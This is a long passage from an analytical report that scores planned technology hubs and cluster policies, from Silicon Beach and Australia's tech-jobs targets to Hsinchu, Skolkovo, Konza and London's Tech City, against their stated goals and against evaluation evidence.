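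Offices emptied as well. In Bisnow's *With Layoffs And Subleases On The Rise, Once-Bustling Tech Hub Playa Vista*, brokers' estimates of the share of Playa Vista's office space that was vacant or on offer ranged from 25% to 37%. One broker's figure of 30.4% doesn't match the floor space given beside it, which works out at about 16%. By 2026 the problem had eased but not ended. CoStar's *Here are the LA markets waiting on an office comeback* listed Culver City, Marina del Rey and Venice as having the county's highest vacancy rates, with Meta trying to sublet more than 182,000 square feet in Playa Vista. But tenants were also moving into Marina del Rey and Venice faster than anywhere else in the region.

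### The success a few miles south

The region's most valuable start-ups are mostly in South Bay towns such as El Segundo, Hawthorne and Torrance, and they make rockets, satellites and weapons. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Defense, Aerospace Top Unicorn Startups* reported that military and aerospace companies received 38% of the region's venture capital in 2025. Military and aerospace start-ups worth at least $1 billion had a combined value of $416 billion, or 78% of the value of all Los Angeles start-ups worth that much. SpaceX, which probably accounts for most of the $416 billion, was founded in 2002, ten years before the Venice meeting.

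Aerospace also added 11,000 jobs in Los Angeles County between 2022 and 2024, for a total of 58,700. In June 1990, though, the county had about 132,000 jobs in aerospace products and parts alone. The new companies are hiring where others have built aircraft and missiles for generations, and the chief executive of the satellite maker K2 Space gave the number of engineers and technicians there as a reason to be in the city. Wars abroad and a trillion-dollar defence budget drew investors' interest. It's hard to see what the Silicon Beach campaign contributed to any of this.

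Anyone who judged the campaign by the region's total venture funding would credit it for SpaceX, while someone who looked at offices in Playa Vista would call it a failure, even though Apple and Amazon have both expanded in Culver City. Both verdicts are defensible because the campaign had no agreed measure of success.

### Australia's start-up forecast

Australia did have data on its start-ups, and the first figures were discouraging. Deloitte's *Silicon Beach* (2012) compared more than 1,000 Australian technology start-ups with over 50,000 elsewhere, and found that fewer than 5% of the Australian ones were growing into sustainable global businesses. American start-ups raised 4.8 times as much money as Australian ones in their early stages and 100 times as much when they were ready to expand. The 5% is not as bad as it sounds, since most start-ups fail everywhere. One global estimate from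 the same year was that 11 out of 12 do.

Five months later, PwC published a much more hopeful forecast in *The Startup Economy* (2013), which Google had commissioned. PwC estimated that Australia had about 1,500 technology start-ups, which employed 9,500 people and produced 0.1% of GDP. It projected that start-ups could reach 1.1% of GDP and 108,474 jobs by 2023, then 4% and 541,253 jobs by 2033.

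The model behind these figures is mostly a calculation of what a 4% share would require. Start-ups would need A$160 billion of revenue, with A$120 billion coming from 600 companies earning A$200 million each and the rest from 5,000 younger companies. PwC counted 67% of revenue as a contribution to GDP, which gives about A$107 billion. At A$300,000 of revenue per employee, the A$160 billion would support roughly 533,000 jobs.

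PwC also assumed that 1% of start-ups would reach A$200 million in their eighth year. So 600 successes would require 60,000 start-ups, nearly all founded by about 2026. Australians founded about 1,000 in 2012.

PwC described the result as a potential that depended on "a concerted effort" from entrepreneurs, educators, government and business. AFP's *Australia poised for start-up boom, Google study finds* (2013) included this condition in the article but not in the headline. The condition makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because if start-ups fall short, its defenders can reply that the effort wasn't concerted enough.

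### Did start-ups reach the 2023 milestone?

The answer depends on what counts as a start-up. PwC called its definition "fuzzy", but the definition did cap annual revenue at A$5 million. On PwC's assumptions, 108,474 jobs meant about A$32.5 billion of revenue, which would take at least 6,500 companies even if each earned the maximum. The 600 big successes that the 2033 figure relied on would no longer count as start-ups under that limit.

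A broad definition of the tech sector makes PwC's forecast very easy to meet. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, includes telecoms companies and technology work inside other industries. On that basis, technology was already 6.1% of GDP in the 2015 financial year, according to Capital Brief's *Tech sector contributed $249b to economy in FY25*, and Australia would have beaten PwC's 2033 figure within about two years of the forecast's publication.

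PwC presumably meant companies that began as Australian start-ups, whatever their size now. Official job statistics classify workers by occupation and industry, so they don't identify those companies. The Tech Council of Australia (2022) counted 99 technology companies created over three decades that had reached a value of A$100 million, including 20 worth at least A$1 billion. To supply all the jobs in the 2023 milestone, those 99 would have needed nearly 1,100 employees each on average. That seems high, but smaller companies would have contributed too, so it's unclear whether Australia reached the milestone.

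Australia has produced software companies that sell to customers all over the world, including Atlassian (workplace software), Canva (design) and WiseTech (logistics). ShareCafe reported that Australia's exports of software licences had grown twentyfold in a decade to A$8 billion, about 1% of all exports. Public policy may have helped, since the government already offered a research tax credit and matched private venture funds, but PwC thought that government was unlikely to be the catalyst.

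### The target of 1.2 million technology jobs

StartupAUS formed alongside the PwC study, with Google and PwC among its first members, and grew into the Tech Council of Australia, a lobby group, in 2021. The council set goals of one million technology jobs by 2025 and 1.2 million by 2030. The Labor Party adopted the 2030 goal in its 2022 election campaign, and it became a government target.

The industry department, DISR, tracked the target using the council's definition, which counts people in 25 technology occupations wherever they work, plus everyone else employed in four technology industries. It therefore includes both a programmer at a bank and a receptionist at a telecoms company. The table combines figures from DISR's *Digital Technology Jobs Update* (2026) with earlier ones from InnovationAus, the Australian Government's *Number of Aussie tech workers on the rise* and Information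 Age's *Australia not on track to meet 2030 tech jobs target*.

| Date | Technology jobs | Assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 861,000 | Tech Council sets its goals |
| August 2022 | 903,986 | Government target in place |
| February 2023 | 935,000 | Ministers: on track |
| May 2025 | About 950,000 | DISR: not on track |
| November 2025 | 979,199 | DISR: 131,000 short by 2030 |
| February 2026 | 999,053 | DISR: 71,000 short by 2030 |

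The Tech Council's own 2026 report put the total at 977,000 in November 2025, about 2% below its goal for that year, according to *Australia's tech workforce nears 1 million amid AI* (Tarre, 2026). The country was further behind the pace needed to reach the 2030 target of 1.2 million. A straight line from August 2022 to that target in August 2030 passes 1,033,000 in February 2026, about 34,000 more jobs than the country had that month.

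DISR made three projections from its February data. If jobs grow at the average rate of the previous eight quarters, Australia would miss the target by 71,000. At the rate before a dip in 2024–25, it would reach the target by February 2028, and at the average rate of the last four quarters, by May 2027. The 2027 date looks like a mistake, because jobs rose by about 41,900 in the year to February 2026, and at that pace adding the remaining 201,000 would take until around the end of 2030.

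These projections are also very unstable. Two quarters earlier, DISR (2026) had projected a shortfall of 210,000. The projected shortfall then shrank by 139,000 while the number of jobs rose by about 41,000. Extrapolation had also erred in the other direction. In 2023, when jobs were growing by 8% a year, Information Age's *Australia closes in on 1.2 million tech workers* projected that the total would reach 1.2 million in 2026.

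In the same article, the Australian Computer Society (ACS), a professional body, raised the more basic objection that the target lacked ambition, because the workforce was on course to reach 1.2 million by about 2027 anyway. If that had been right, the government could have met its target without its policies creating any jobs.

ACS uses a different definition. Its *AI opportunity at risk without skilled tech workforce* (2026) reports that its count fell by 0.3% in 2025 to 967,000, the first fall on record. DISR's count rose by 0.4% in the year to November 2025. Both counts were nearly flat, but one could be reported as a decline and the other as growth. ACS now forecasts just over 1.2 million by 2035, down from almost 1.48 million in its forecast a year earlier. *The Geography of Australia's Digital Industries* (Hajkowicz, Evans and colleagues, 2023) counted only digital occupations, and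 its figures imply a national total of about 595,000.

There may be no official result to check in 2030. DISR stopped its quarterly updates because the statistics bureau was changing its labour survey. In August 2026 DISR also stopped using the target to measure its own performance, as Information Age's *1.2m tech job target pulled from government KPIs* (2026) reported. The Tech Council explained that many influences on technology jobs are outside the department's control, which was also true in 2022.

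### A goal reached early, and a borrowed number

The Tech Council did better on its other main goal, which was for the tech sector to contribute A$250 billion to GDP by 2030. In March 2026 it announced that the sector had effectively reached this goal by contributing A$248.5 billion in 2025 (CFOtech Australia's *Australia tech sector hits AUD $250bn GDP milestone early* (2026)). Technology companies contributed A$126.2 billion of that, and the rest is an estimate of technology-related activity in other industries.

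The goal was also set in dollars, with no allowance for inflation or growth in the rest of the economy. The sector's share of GDP was 8.5% in 2021 and 8.9% in 2025. If the share had stayed at 8.5%, the sector's contribution would still have risen from A$167 billion to about A$237 billion. The comparison is rough because different researchers produced the two estimates, but most of the increase seems to have come from growth in nominal GDP.

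Datacentre companies have also cited the national count of technology jobs. Mandala's *Empowering Australia's Digital Future* (2024), which five operators commissioned, showed 9,600 datacentre jobs beside 935,000 technology jobs in one chart. AirTrunk's *Empowering Australia's Digital Future with Data Centres* then stated that datacentres "underpin 935,000 Australian tech jobs". The Tech Council, which produced the 935,000 figure, told The Sydney Morning Herald (*$3.1m per job*, 2026) that many of those jobs would exist wherever the datacentres were. Mandala said it had included the number only for context. It forecast that datacentres themselves would add 8,300 operating jobs by 2030, about 3% of the 265,000 more technology jobs that the national target then required.

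### What a forecast that could be scored would have said

For Los Angeles, the promoters could have predicted that start-ups based in the Silicon Beach neighbourhoods would raise a specific share of American venture capital in 2020–22, as measured by a named data firm. Using a share would have adjusted for the national boom and slump, and averaging over three years would have reduced the effect of a single huge deal. Naming the neighbourhoods would have excluded SpaceX.

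PwC could have listed the companies it counted in 2013, committed to counting them and later start-ups however large they grew, and promised to publish their Australian employment in 2023. It could also have named specific measures instead of a "concerted effort" and given one forecast with them and one without.

The government's target needed fewer changes, because it had a figure, a definition and a regular count. It lacked a precise date, since "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of the year, and it lacked a projection of what would happen without new policy. It also needed a commitment to continue the count until the deadline, ideally under a body with no stake in the result.

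## Hubs built by plan: seven cases scored against their targets

Governments that plan a hub usually publish at least a sentence about its purpose, whereas the promoters of Silicon Beach never agreed on what would count as success. Several planned hubs are now old enough to check against their stated aims.

### The scoring rule

A hub qualifies for the tally if its backers launched it at least ten years ago and published a target or stated an aim. It gets separate scores for jobs, domestic firms and spillovers, the returns that supporters of hosting promise. "Met" means the hub reached its published number or, where its backers gave only an aim, clearly achieved that aim. "Partly met" means it made real progress but fell short, or succeeded only after the target or the area changed. "Missed" means it fell far short, or researchers looked for the effect and mostly didn't find it. "No usable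 record" means no figure or study is good enough to judge by.

A hub counts as a success if it met at least one return and missed none. This rule is lenient because it gives credit for gross jobs, and because a hub that nobody has studied can't miss a return. It also does not test whether policy caused the result.

### Malaysia, Russia and Kenya

Malaysia launched the Multimedia Super Corridor (MSC) in 1996, centred on a new town, Cyberjaya. Qualifying companies received "MSC status", which carried tax breaks and other privileges. The government wanted at least 500 companies to have it, and Malaysiakini's *MSC doing better than what critics say* reported that 541 did. By September 2003 there were 930, according to The Star's *930 companies get MSC status* (2003), and about 650 of them were Malaysian-owned. The target was easier to meet than it looks, because the government itself granted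 the status.

The scheme produced jobs, but only partly where its planners intended. In 2003, just 152 of the 930 companies operated in Cyberjaya's flagship zone. The Edge Malaysia later put the total at 3,881 companies and about 160,000 jobs, but by then the scheme covered 44 sites across the country. Cyberjaya had 315 companies with MSC status 16 years after its launch, according to Oxford Business Group's *Digital growth*, which attributes years of weak interest in the town to the Asian financial crisis.

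The evidence on spillovers is poor. The agency running the corridor said MSC companies' research spending had reached about 1% of GDP. Malaysia's GDP was then roughly RM350 billion, so that spending would be RM3.5 billion, almost as much as the companies' total sales of RM3.6 billion in 2002. An academic review, *State-led cluster development initiatives*, concluded that the corridor never became an industrial cluster in the strict sense. A likely reason is that companies could keep their tax breaks without doing business with their neighbours.

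Russia began building Skolkovo, an innovation district on the edge of Moscow, in 2010. Sputnik's *Russia's 'Silicon Valley' Says it Will Yield $6.2 Bln for Economy* (2013) reported that the district was to contribute over 200 billion roubles to the economy through 2020 and produce 350 patents. The Skolkovo Foundation (2021), which runs the district, reported that in 2020 its resident companies had revenue of 160 billion roubles, employed 50,500 people and obtained 710 patents.

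It is unclear whether Skolkovo's target of 200 billion roubles was for a single year or a running total. If it was for a single year, the companies fell short even before subtracting what they paid their suppliers. If it was a running total, they may well have passed it, since their revenue in 2018, 2019 and 2020 alone came to about 330 billion roubles. The deadline for the foundation's longer-term goal was also unclear. *Skolkovo aims to contribute 1.5 trillion rubles to Russian GDP by 2030* (Skolkovo Foundation, 2014) gave it as 2030 in the headline and 2020 in the first sentence.

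The job figure has a similar problem to Malaysia's. In the Skolkovo Foundation's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the chairman said that half of its roughly 2,000 start-ups were outside Moscow and the surrounding region. He called Skolkovo an "umbrella" for small innovative companies, which is a reasonable thing for a government to run, but it isn't a district. The state also paid for most of it. *Black holes of Russian economy* (2017), a blog's repost of a report on a state audit, put federal spending on the project at 58.6 billion roubles from 2013 to 2015, and subsidies at almost 78% of the fund's income. In the foundation's *Duma deputies praise Skolkovo, urge expansion of its formula across Russia* (2016), a deputy finance minister praised Skolkovo for beating its targets, but he also sat on its council.

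Kenya broke ground in 2013 on Konza, a planned technology city about 80 kilometres south of Nairobi. The Standard's *Konza City to create 250,000 jobs by 2030* gives the promise in its title. At least 30 companies were working there in August 2026, according to Kenya News Agency's *Konza Technopolis records major progress as Silicon Savannah takes shape* (2026). To supply all the promised jobs, those companies would need more than 8,000 employees each on average. Konza's scores are provisional because the deadline is four years away, but reaching the target would take an extraordinary change.

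Konza's managers once reported 17,000 jobs from works on the first 400 of 5,000 acres (The Standard, *17,000 people hired to build Konza City*). Scaling that figure to the full area gives 212,500, which is not far from 250,000, but people who lay roads and pipes on one plot can move on to the next. *Inside Konza Smart City* (Owuor, 2026) reported that by February 2026 a member of the project's board was discussing a plan for 6,000 jobs.

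Konza's first infrastructure financing came late, in 2017, with funds from Italy, according to The Standard's *'Sleepy no more'*. The project has since allocated more than 100 of 147 land parcels, but private investors still have to put up most of the buildings. The national datacentre seems to be the busiest part of the site. Its clients rose by 27.6% to 171 in a year when Konza's revenue fell by a fifth, according to Mwanaspoti's *Konza Technopolis revenue falls 20pc despite rising investment*. Citizen Digital's *Vision 2030 at 66%* found that new industries there remained limited, and there is little sign that the datacentre has drawn companies to the city.

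### Japan: from one or two sites to 26

In the early 1980s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned a new kind of town, the "technopolis", that would combine high-tech factories, a university and good housing away from the big cities. The ministry's leaders reportedly hoped to build one or two in ten years. Nearly 40 areas applied or enquired, and the government eventually approved 26. *テクノポリスと地域政策*, a review of the Japanese research by 石見 (Iwami), covers this history and its effect on the programme.

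The central government had 26 sites to support and offered each one little. Ube's plan came to 308 billion yen over 17 years, of which the central government was directly responsible for 1.4%. About 60% of the total went on roads, industrial land and similar works. The plans looked alike because the ministry guided all of them and many areas hired the same large consultancies. Local planners set numerical targets without properly considering whether they could reach them.

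The main national incentive let manufacturers that invested in a technopolis deduct an extra 30% of machinery costs and 15% of building costs from their taxable profit immediately, rather than in later years. For a firm that spent $1 million on each and paid 30% tax, this brought forward about $135,000 in tax savings.

LaPoint and Sakabe (2021), in *Place-Based Policies and the Geography of Corporate Investment*, used the staggered start dates of the technopolises to compare eligible firms with others. They found that the tax rule raised investment and employment, and that the investment lasted. But firms in the same areas in industries that didn't qualify had no detectable gains, and may have invested less. The largest companies also did much of their hiring outside the technopolises, which suggests that they used some of the tax savings elsewhere.

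Other studies mostly agree that the local benefits were small. 田端 (Tabata, 1994), in *産業システム変貌下での産業基盤に関する研究*, studied all 26 sites and was fairly positive about their industrial growth, but found a technical gap between incoming and local companies and few networks linking them. Sternberg (1995), in *Supporting Peripheral Economies or Industrial Policy in Favour of National Growth*, found that technopolises were less successful the further they were from the Tokyo–Nagoya–Osaka belt. This was a serious failure, since the programme was partly meant to help regions outside the belt. Okubo and Tomiura (2012), in *Industrial relocation policy, productivity and heterogeneous plants*, found that plants in regions targeted by relocation policies were less productive. According to Suzuki's *Technopolis*, the government ended the programme in 1998.

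Hamamatsu did better than most. Its car, musical instrument and textile industries had matured, and local business people wanted to renew them. They visited Silicon Valley in 1981, formed study groups of small firms from different industries and gradually settled on optical technology. Hamamatsu already had companies to improve, whereas many other sites were trying to attract new ones.

### France, Taiwan and Israel

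The figures for these three are the round numbers that people usually quote, so they are less exact than those above.

Sophia Antipolis opened in 1969 in the woods behind Antibes, on the French Riviera. Its founder, Pierre Laffitte, wanted to bring scientists and companies together outside Paris, in a region that depended mainly on tourism. Around 40,000 people now work there, so it met its aim of bringing skilled jobs to the Riviera. But Ratti (2015), an architect who studies cities, wrote that it never developed beyond a fairly quiet technology park. Most of the large companies there came from elsewhere and set up branch laboratories that had little need for one another. The "missed" score for spillovers in the table relies heavily on Ratti's opinion and could reasonably be "no usable record".

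Taiwan's government opened the Hsinchu Science Park in 1980. The law behind it aimed to attract high-tech industry and skilled people and to stimulate domestic research. By 2000 the park had about 290 companies and around 100,000 workers. TSMC, which the government helped found there in 1987, now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The park is next to two engineering universities and a state research institute that developed chip technology and then transferred it, along with engineers, to new companies. This transfer is a spillover in the strict sense, and it is the main reason Hsinchu gets the top score on every return.

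Yozma was an Israeli government fund rather than a place. In 1993 the government committed $100 million to create a venture capital industry, most of it through ten new private funds. It supplied up to 40% of each fund's money and required each fund to include an experienced foreign investor. If a fund did well, its private partners could buy out the government's share cheaply within five years, and most did. Israeli start-ups raised about $3 billion in 2000.

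That was the peak of the dot-com boom, and the amount fell by about two-thirds over the next three years. But the industry survived, and the state had sold its interest. Yozma gave private investors most of the gains, which attracted foreign partners from whom Israeli fund managers could learn. The fund also began when Israel already had plenty of engineers and start-ups that lacked money. Nobody set a job target for the fund, so it has no usable record on jobs.

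### The scores

| Hub and launch year | Jobs | Domestic firms | Spillovers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia Antipolis, France (1969) | Met | No usable record | Missed | No |
| Hsinchu, Taiwan (1980) | Met | Met | Met | Yes |
| Technopolis, Japan (1984) | Partly met | Missed | Missed | No |
| Yozma, Israel (1993) | No usable record | Met | Met | Yes |
| Multimedia Super Corridor, Malaysia (1996) | Partly met | Met | Missed | No |
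| Skolkovo, Russia (2010) | Partly met | Partly met | No usable record | No |
| Konza, Kenya (2013) | Missed so far | Missed so far | No usable record | No |

Two of the seven hubs succeeded. Only one clearly missed its jobs target, and its deadline is 2030. Three of the five hubs with a usable record on spillovers missed their spillover targets. A government is therefore more likely to keep a promise that a hub will employ people than a promise that other firms will benefit.

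### The American programme, which is too young to score

The largest recent attempt is the US Tech Hubs programme, which the CHIPS and Science Act created in 2022. The Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration (EDA) runs it. Congress authorised $10 billion over five years but had appropriated just over $800 million by July 2026, according to EDA's *Regional Technology and Innovation Hubs (Tech Hubs)*. In October 2023 EDA named 31 regional groups of companies, universities and local bodies as hubs, and in July 2024 it awarded $504 million to 12 of them.

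In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the next round of awards, $210 million for six more hubs. The new administration withdrew them in May, as Bisnow's *Trump Admin Yanks $210M From 'Rushed' Projects* reported. The Commerce Department said that the money hadn't been available when officials announced the awards, and that officials had relied on applications almost a year old. It promised a new competition.

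In July 2026 the Commerce Department chose six hubs to share $169 million. EDA's *U.S. Department of Commerce Intends to Invest $169 Million in Tech Hubs* (2026) lists them, including hubs for drug manufacturing in Virginia, quantum technology around Illinois, and nuclear energy in Idaho and Wyoming. FedScoop reports that only two of the hubs that had lost awards, those in Maine and Missouri, won again. In October a semiconductor hub in Texas and Oklahoma announced $24 million from the department, according to SMU, the university that leads it.

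EDA's *FY 2025 Regional Technology and Innovation Hub Program Notice of Funding Opportunity* aims for the regions to become globally competitive in about ten years. Nobody can fairly score that before the early 2030s. By then, hubs that did poorly will be able to point out that they got a fraction of the authorised money, and some will add that a cancelled award lost them a year and a half. Both excuses would be partly true, so EDA should record now what each hub expects to achieve with the money it actually has.

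A similar programme, the Build Back Better Regional Challenge, has early results, though its grants run until spring 2027. Wink (2026), in *The US government is running the biggest pro-entrepreneurship experiment in American history*, found that 11 of its 21 regional coalitions had built standing organisations and four had won further federal awards. The success rate is therefore 52% or 19%, depending on the measure, and neither measure counts jobs or firms. In 2022, Wink interviewed a coalition leader who had promised to change a region's workforce, training, science and start-ups all at once because the grant application called for it.

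### How the choice of cases changes the answer

Those 21 coalitions are a better sample than the seven hubs in the table, because the government fixed the list of coalitions at the start. The seven hubs were hand-picked because people still talk about them, and a different writer could easily have picked seven others.

People remember the best-known successes and the failures that were expensive or made absurd promises, but they mostly forget small failures. In the 1960s a group of companies in New Jersey hired Frederick Terman, who had built up engineering at Stanford, to plan a university that would do for New Jersey what Stanford had done for Silicon Valley. The companies wouldn't cooperate and the plan failed. Terman tried again in Dallas and failed again. These attempts are known mainly because two historians wrote about them 30 years later, and there must be many others that nobody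 wrote about.

Changing targets also distort the record. Malaysia's corridor looks healthy if one counts companies in 44 places, but much less so if one counts only those in Cyberjaya. If Konza ends up with 6,000 jobs, its managers could say they delivered the plan, though that would be 2.4% of the jobs originally promised.

With only seven cases, adding one or two can change the result a lot. Ireland and Singapore, covered in their own sections, would both count as successes under this rule. INSEAD Knowledge names Ghana's Hope City and India's Amaravati among the failures.

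| Change to the list | Successes | Hubs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| Add Ireland and Singapore | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| Add Hope City and Amaravati | 2 | 9 | 22% |
| Remove Hsinchu and Yozma | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Remove Skolkovo and Konza, the two youngest | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Count Japan's 26 technopolises separately, with Hamamatsu a success | 3 | 32 | 9% |

A government's consultant could defend the 44% and an opponent the 9%, both using real cases. The last row may be the fairest because Japan's list includes forgotten places, but it gives a small prefectural site the same weight as Hsinchu. Reclassifying Sophia Antipolis's spillovers as "no usable record" would alone raise the original rate to 43%.

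Even if the seven hubs had been drawn at random, two successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 71% for the true success rate. A forecaster can conclude from the tally that planned hubs often fall short, and that spillovers fall short more than jobs do. Complete lists of projects, or the statistical studies in the next section, "What evaluations of cluster programmes found", are better sources for an actual rate.

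### Wadhwa's claim

The entrepreneur and academic Vivek Wadhwa made the best-known case for pessimism in *Why Silicon Valley Can’t Be Copied*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2013. He argued that hundreds of regions had spent tens of billions of dollars trying to copy Silicon Valley, and added, "I don't know of a single success." He blamed the standard formula of picking a fashionable industry, building a science park beside a university, subsidising companies to move in and setting up a pool of venture capital.

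If success means another Silicon Valley, Wadhwa was right and probably still is. No planned hub has produced as many important companies across as many industries. But a government could miss this very high standard and still get a good return on its money.

If success means that a planned hub did what it was built to do, Hsinchu refutes the claim. It followed most of the formula, and by 2013 it had been a centre of the world's chip industry for years. Hsinchu is older than the cluster plans that became popular after the Harvard professor Michael Porter published his theory of clusters in 1990, but it still counts because Wadhwa's own account starts with Terman in the 1960s. Singapore's biomedical programme, which began in 2000 and followed the formula closely, also beat its targets for jobs and output.

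Still, a few counterexamples don't show that the formula usually works. If "hundreds" means at least 200 attempts, three successes would be a rate of at most 1.5%. The real rate is probably higher, since Wadhwa didn't publish a list and many of the other attempts may have met more modest aims, but nobody seems to have counted.

Wadhwa's explanation is more useful than his claim. He thought Silicon Valley depended on engineers who changed jobs often, shared information and came from all over the world. Of the technology start-ups founded there from 1995 to 2005, 52.4% had a founder born abroad. He warned that American visa limits would send immigrant engineers home, where they might build real competitors. Taiwan had already benefited in a similar way. By 2000, engineers who had worked in the United States had founded about 40% of the companies in Hsinchu.

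### What the successes had in common

Hsinchu and Yozma both had time, skilled people arriving from abroad, domestic research and customers in other countries. Two cases are bound to share many things that didn't matter, so it is worth checking whether the other five lacked these advantages.

Sophia Antipolis has had 57 years and Malaysia's corridor 30, so neither lacked time. Yozma's main results came within seven years, although Israel had been funding industrial research for more than two decades before that. Most hubs probably need time, but a government can't defend a 20-year-old hub by asking for patience.

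Research alone wasn't enough either. Japan's clearest example is Tsukuba, a science city that the cabinet approved in 1963. Shin (2002) reported in *Regional Innovation Systems of Tsukuba, Japan* that its national institutes employed about 13,000 scientists and engineers and received 36% of the national research institutes' budget. Critics still found few new companies and little cooperation between institutes. The plan called for 220,000 people by 1990, but the city had only 188,000 in 1999. Skolkovo also had good scientists, and Russia has a long scientific tradition. In Taiwan, the state institute's engineers left to run factories, and that seems to have mattered more than the amount of research.

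The supply of skilled people may separate the two groups better. Israel received hundreds of thousands of immigrants from the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, many of them engineers, while Taiwan drew its own engineers back from California. Many of Tsukuba's researchers commuted from Tokyo, 60 kilometres away, because they wanted better schools and shops. Skolkovo lost its most prominent foreign partner in 2022, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its work with the district's university after Russia invaded Ukraine. There are no comparable figures on returning engineers for the other hubs, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

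Foreign customers are the easiest of the four to check. Hsinchu's chipmakers and Israel's start-ups sold mainly abroad. Malaysia's MSC companies exported only 17% of their sales in 2002, and Skolkovo's chairman said only that "some" of its start-ups were exporting. An article in The Conversation argued that a start-up sector also needs large local companies willing to buy its technology. But Australia's Atlassian and Canva found their customers overseas, which suggests that large local buyers aren't essential.

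Japan's technopolises are a less clear case. Their branch plants, especially the chip factories of Kyushu, supplied companies that exported worldwide. But the parent companies kept research and decision-making in the big cities, so local firms had little contact with foreign customers. This may be the closest precedent for a datacentre that exports computing, because the company that deals with its customers is also usually based elsewhere.

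## What evaluations of cluster programmes found

The seven hub scores show whether governments got what they wanted, but not what would have happened without the policy. This is easier to estimate for cluster programmes, because a typical programme supports a known list of firms or places for a known period, so economists can compare them with similar ones that got no support.

### How a comparison works

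Suppose a government supports the software firms in one town, and their employment rises from 1,000 to 1,300 in five years. In a similar town without support, it rises from 1,000 to 1,200. This suggests that 200 of the supported town's 300 new jobs would have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 100. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one change from another. It only works if both towns would have grown at the same pace without the programme. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether they grew at the same pace beforehand. If the supported town was already adding 20 more jobs a year than the other, that difference could explain all 100.

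Supported places often have a head start. Governments like to back places that are doing well, and the firms that apply tend to be ambitious. In 2005 France launched a €1.5 billion programme of "competitiveness clusters". *The Effects of Cluster Policy on Innovation* (Uyarra and Ramlogan, 2012) describes research by Fontagné and colleagues on firms in the places and industries that later received the programme's top label. In 1994 those firms were already exporting up to 5.84 times as much as other firms in the same industries. Anyone who compared the two groups' exports after 2005 without knowing this would have credited the programme with an advantage the firms already had.

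### Two reviews that disagree about innovation

Uyarra and Ramlogan reviewed evaluations of 16 cluster programmes in developed countries for Nesta, a British body that promotes innovation. They found "no clear and unambiguous evidence" that the programmes had strong, lasting effects on innovation, productivity or employment.

That verdict is partly about the quality of the evaluations. The authorities that ran the programmes commissioned most of the evaluations, sometimes to justify further funding. Most evaluators worked during the programme or within three years of its end, and relied on surveys of participants. Few looked at employment. In two evaluations that did, both in England, evaluators credited Yorkshire's programme with 7,775 jobs and the West Midlands' with 6,647 jobs "created or safeguarded".

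The English evaluators also estimated that 27% of the benefit in Yorkshire and 44% in the West Midlands would have happened anyway. Bartik's estimates of how often American business incentives change firms' decisions imply a share of at least 75%. Cluster support may change firms' plans more than tax breaks do, but it seems more likely that firms exaggerated the effect of the money they had received when evaluators asked about it.

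Funders can also object to unwelcome conclusions. Duranton (2011) judged the case for cluster policies feeble. He wrote in his acknowledgements that the institution that funded the paper had asked to remain anonymous after "disagreeing very strongly" with him.

Wise, Wilson and Smith's later review, *Evidencing the benefits of cluster programmes*, was more positive. It found significant evidence in the literature that cluster programmes increase innovation in firms, some evidence that they raise productivity, and no significant evidence that they raise employment.

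They also compared the results of six programmes in five countries, but most are weaker evidence because they report what participants said. For example, 55% of companies in the Danish programme said they had developed new products, services or processes because of the cluster, or planned to. In one of the two Swedish programmes, 71.2% of companies had faster revenue growth than the national average for their industry, but only 50.9% had faster employment growth. The Norwegian evaluators used a control group and found that cluster companies had 7.3% higher sales.

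The Danish figures also show productivity rising 9% a year over nine years at companies that took part in research collaborations, enough to more than double it. Companies that join research projects are probably growing quickly already, so the programme is unlikely to have caused more than a small part of the rise.

The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because they asked different questions. Wise and colleagues asked whether studies had found an effect on innovation, while Uyarra and Ramlogan asked whether the effect was clear and lasted. A programme can help firms launch products while it is funded but change little afterwards. Neither review found good evidence of an effect on jobs.

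### Tech City in London

In November 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, announced a plan to speed up the growth of a technology cluster around the Old Street roundabout in east London, where there were already about 2,800 technology firms. The government marketed the area, set up an agency to help investors, gave tax breaks to people who backed young companies, and offered business support to small groups of promising firms.

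*Does Light Touch Cluster Policy Work?* (Nathan, 2019) evaluates the programme using a business register that covers more than 99% of British economic activity. It defines the cluster as 25 small census areas within a kilometre of the roundabout. No other part of London was quite like the cluster, so Nathan compared it with a "synthetic" Tech City, a weighted average of areas drawn from 213 elsewhere in London. He set the weights so that the synthetic cluster resembled the real one before the programme. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between them afterwards. To see how often a similar gap appeared by chance, he repeated the calculation for each of the 213 areas as if the government had supported that one instead.

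He found that the programme raised the number of digital technology workplaces (mainly hardware and software) by 27%, or 108, and employment in them by 44%. He puts the extra jobs at 1,167, but a 44% rise from the earlier average of 173 jobs in each of 25 areas would have added about 1,900. The number of workplaces in advertising, media, design and similar work, which had long dominated the area, rose by 7.9%.

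A larger cluster didn't clearly make its firms more productive. Revenue per worker rose by 13.9% in media and design but fell by 4.3% in digital technology, and neither result held up when Nathan changed details of his method. He also found no increase in the number of very fast-growing firms.

The main difficulty is that newspapers had already made "Silicon Roundabout" famous in 2008, two years before the government announced the programme. When Nathan reran the analysis as if the programme had begun in 2008, he found a 35% gap in digital technology workplaces for 2008–10. He divided each effect by the number of years and got 11.6% a year for 2008–10 and 3.9% a year for 2011–17. He concluded that the government had mostly been taking advantage of growth that was already under way.

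The yearly comparison may understate Tech City's effect. The estimates appear to be averages over each period, so dividing the earlier one by three and the later one by seven makes the later one look smaller. Without the division, the effect on workplaces is still larger before the programme (35% against 27%), but the effect on jobs is larger afterwards (44% against 28%). Tech City may therefore have added some jobs, but the earlier surge makes it very hard to say how many.

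Some of the growth also meant losses for other parts of London. Of the 2,082 technology workplaces that entered the area between 2016 and 2017, 23% had moved from elsewhere in the city. The programme was meant to attract foreign investment too, but most of the new arrivals were British-owned.

Nathan argued in a piece for the LSE that light-touch policies may work for established clusters but are less likely to grow one from scratch. This matters for governments that cite London, because most are starting with far fewer than 2,800 firms.

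### France: a programme for struggling firms

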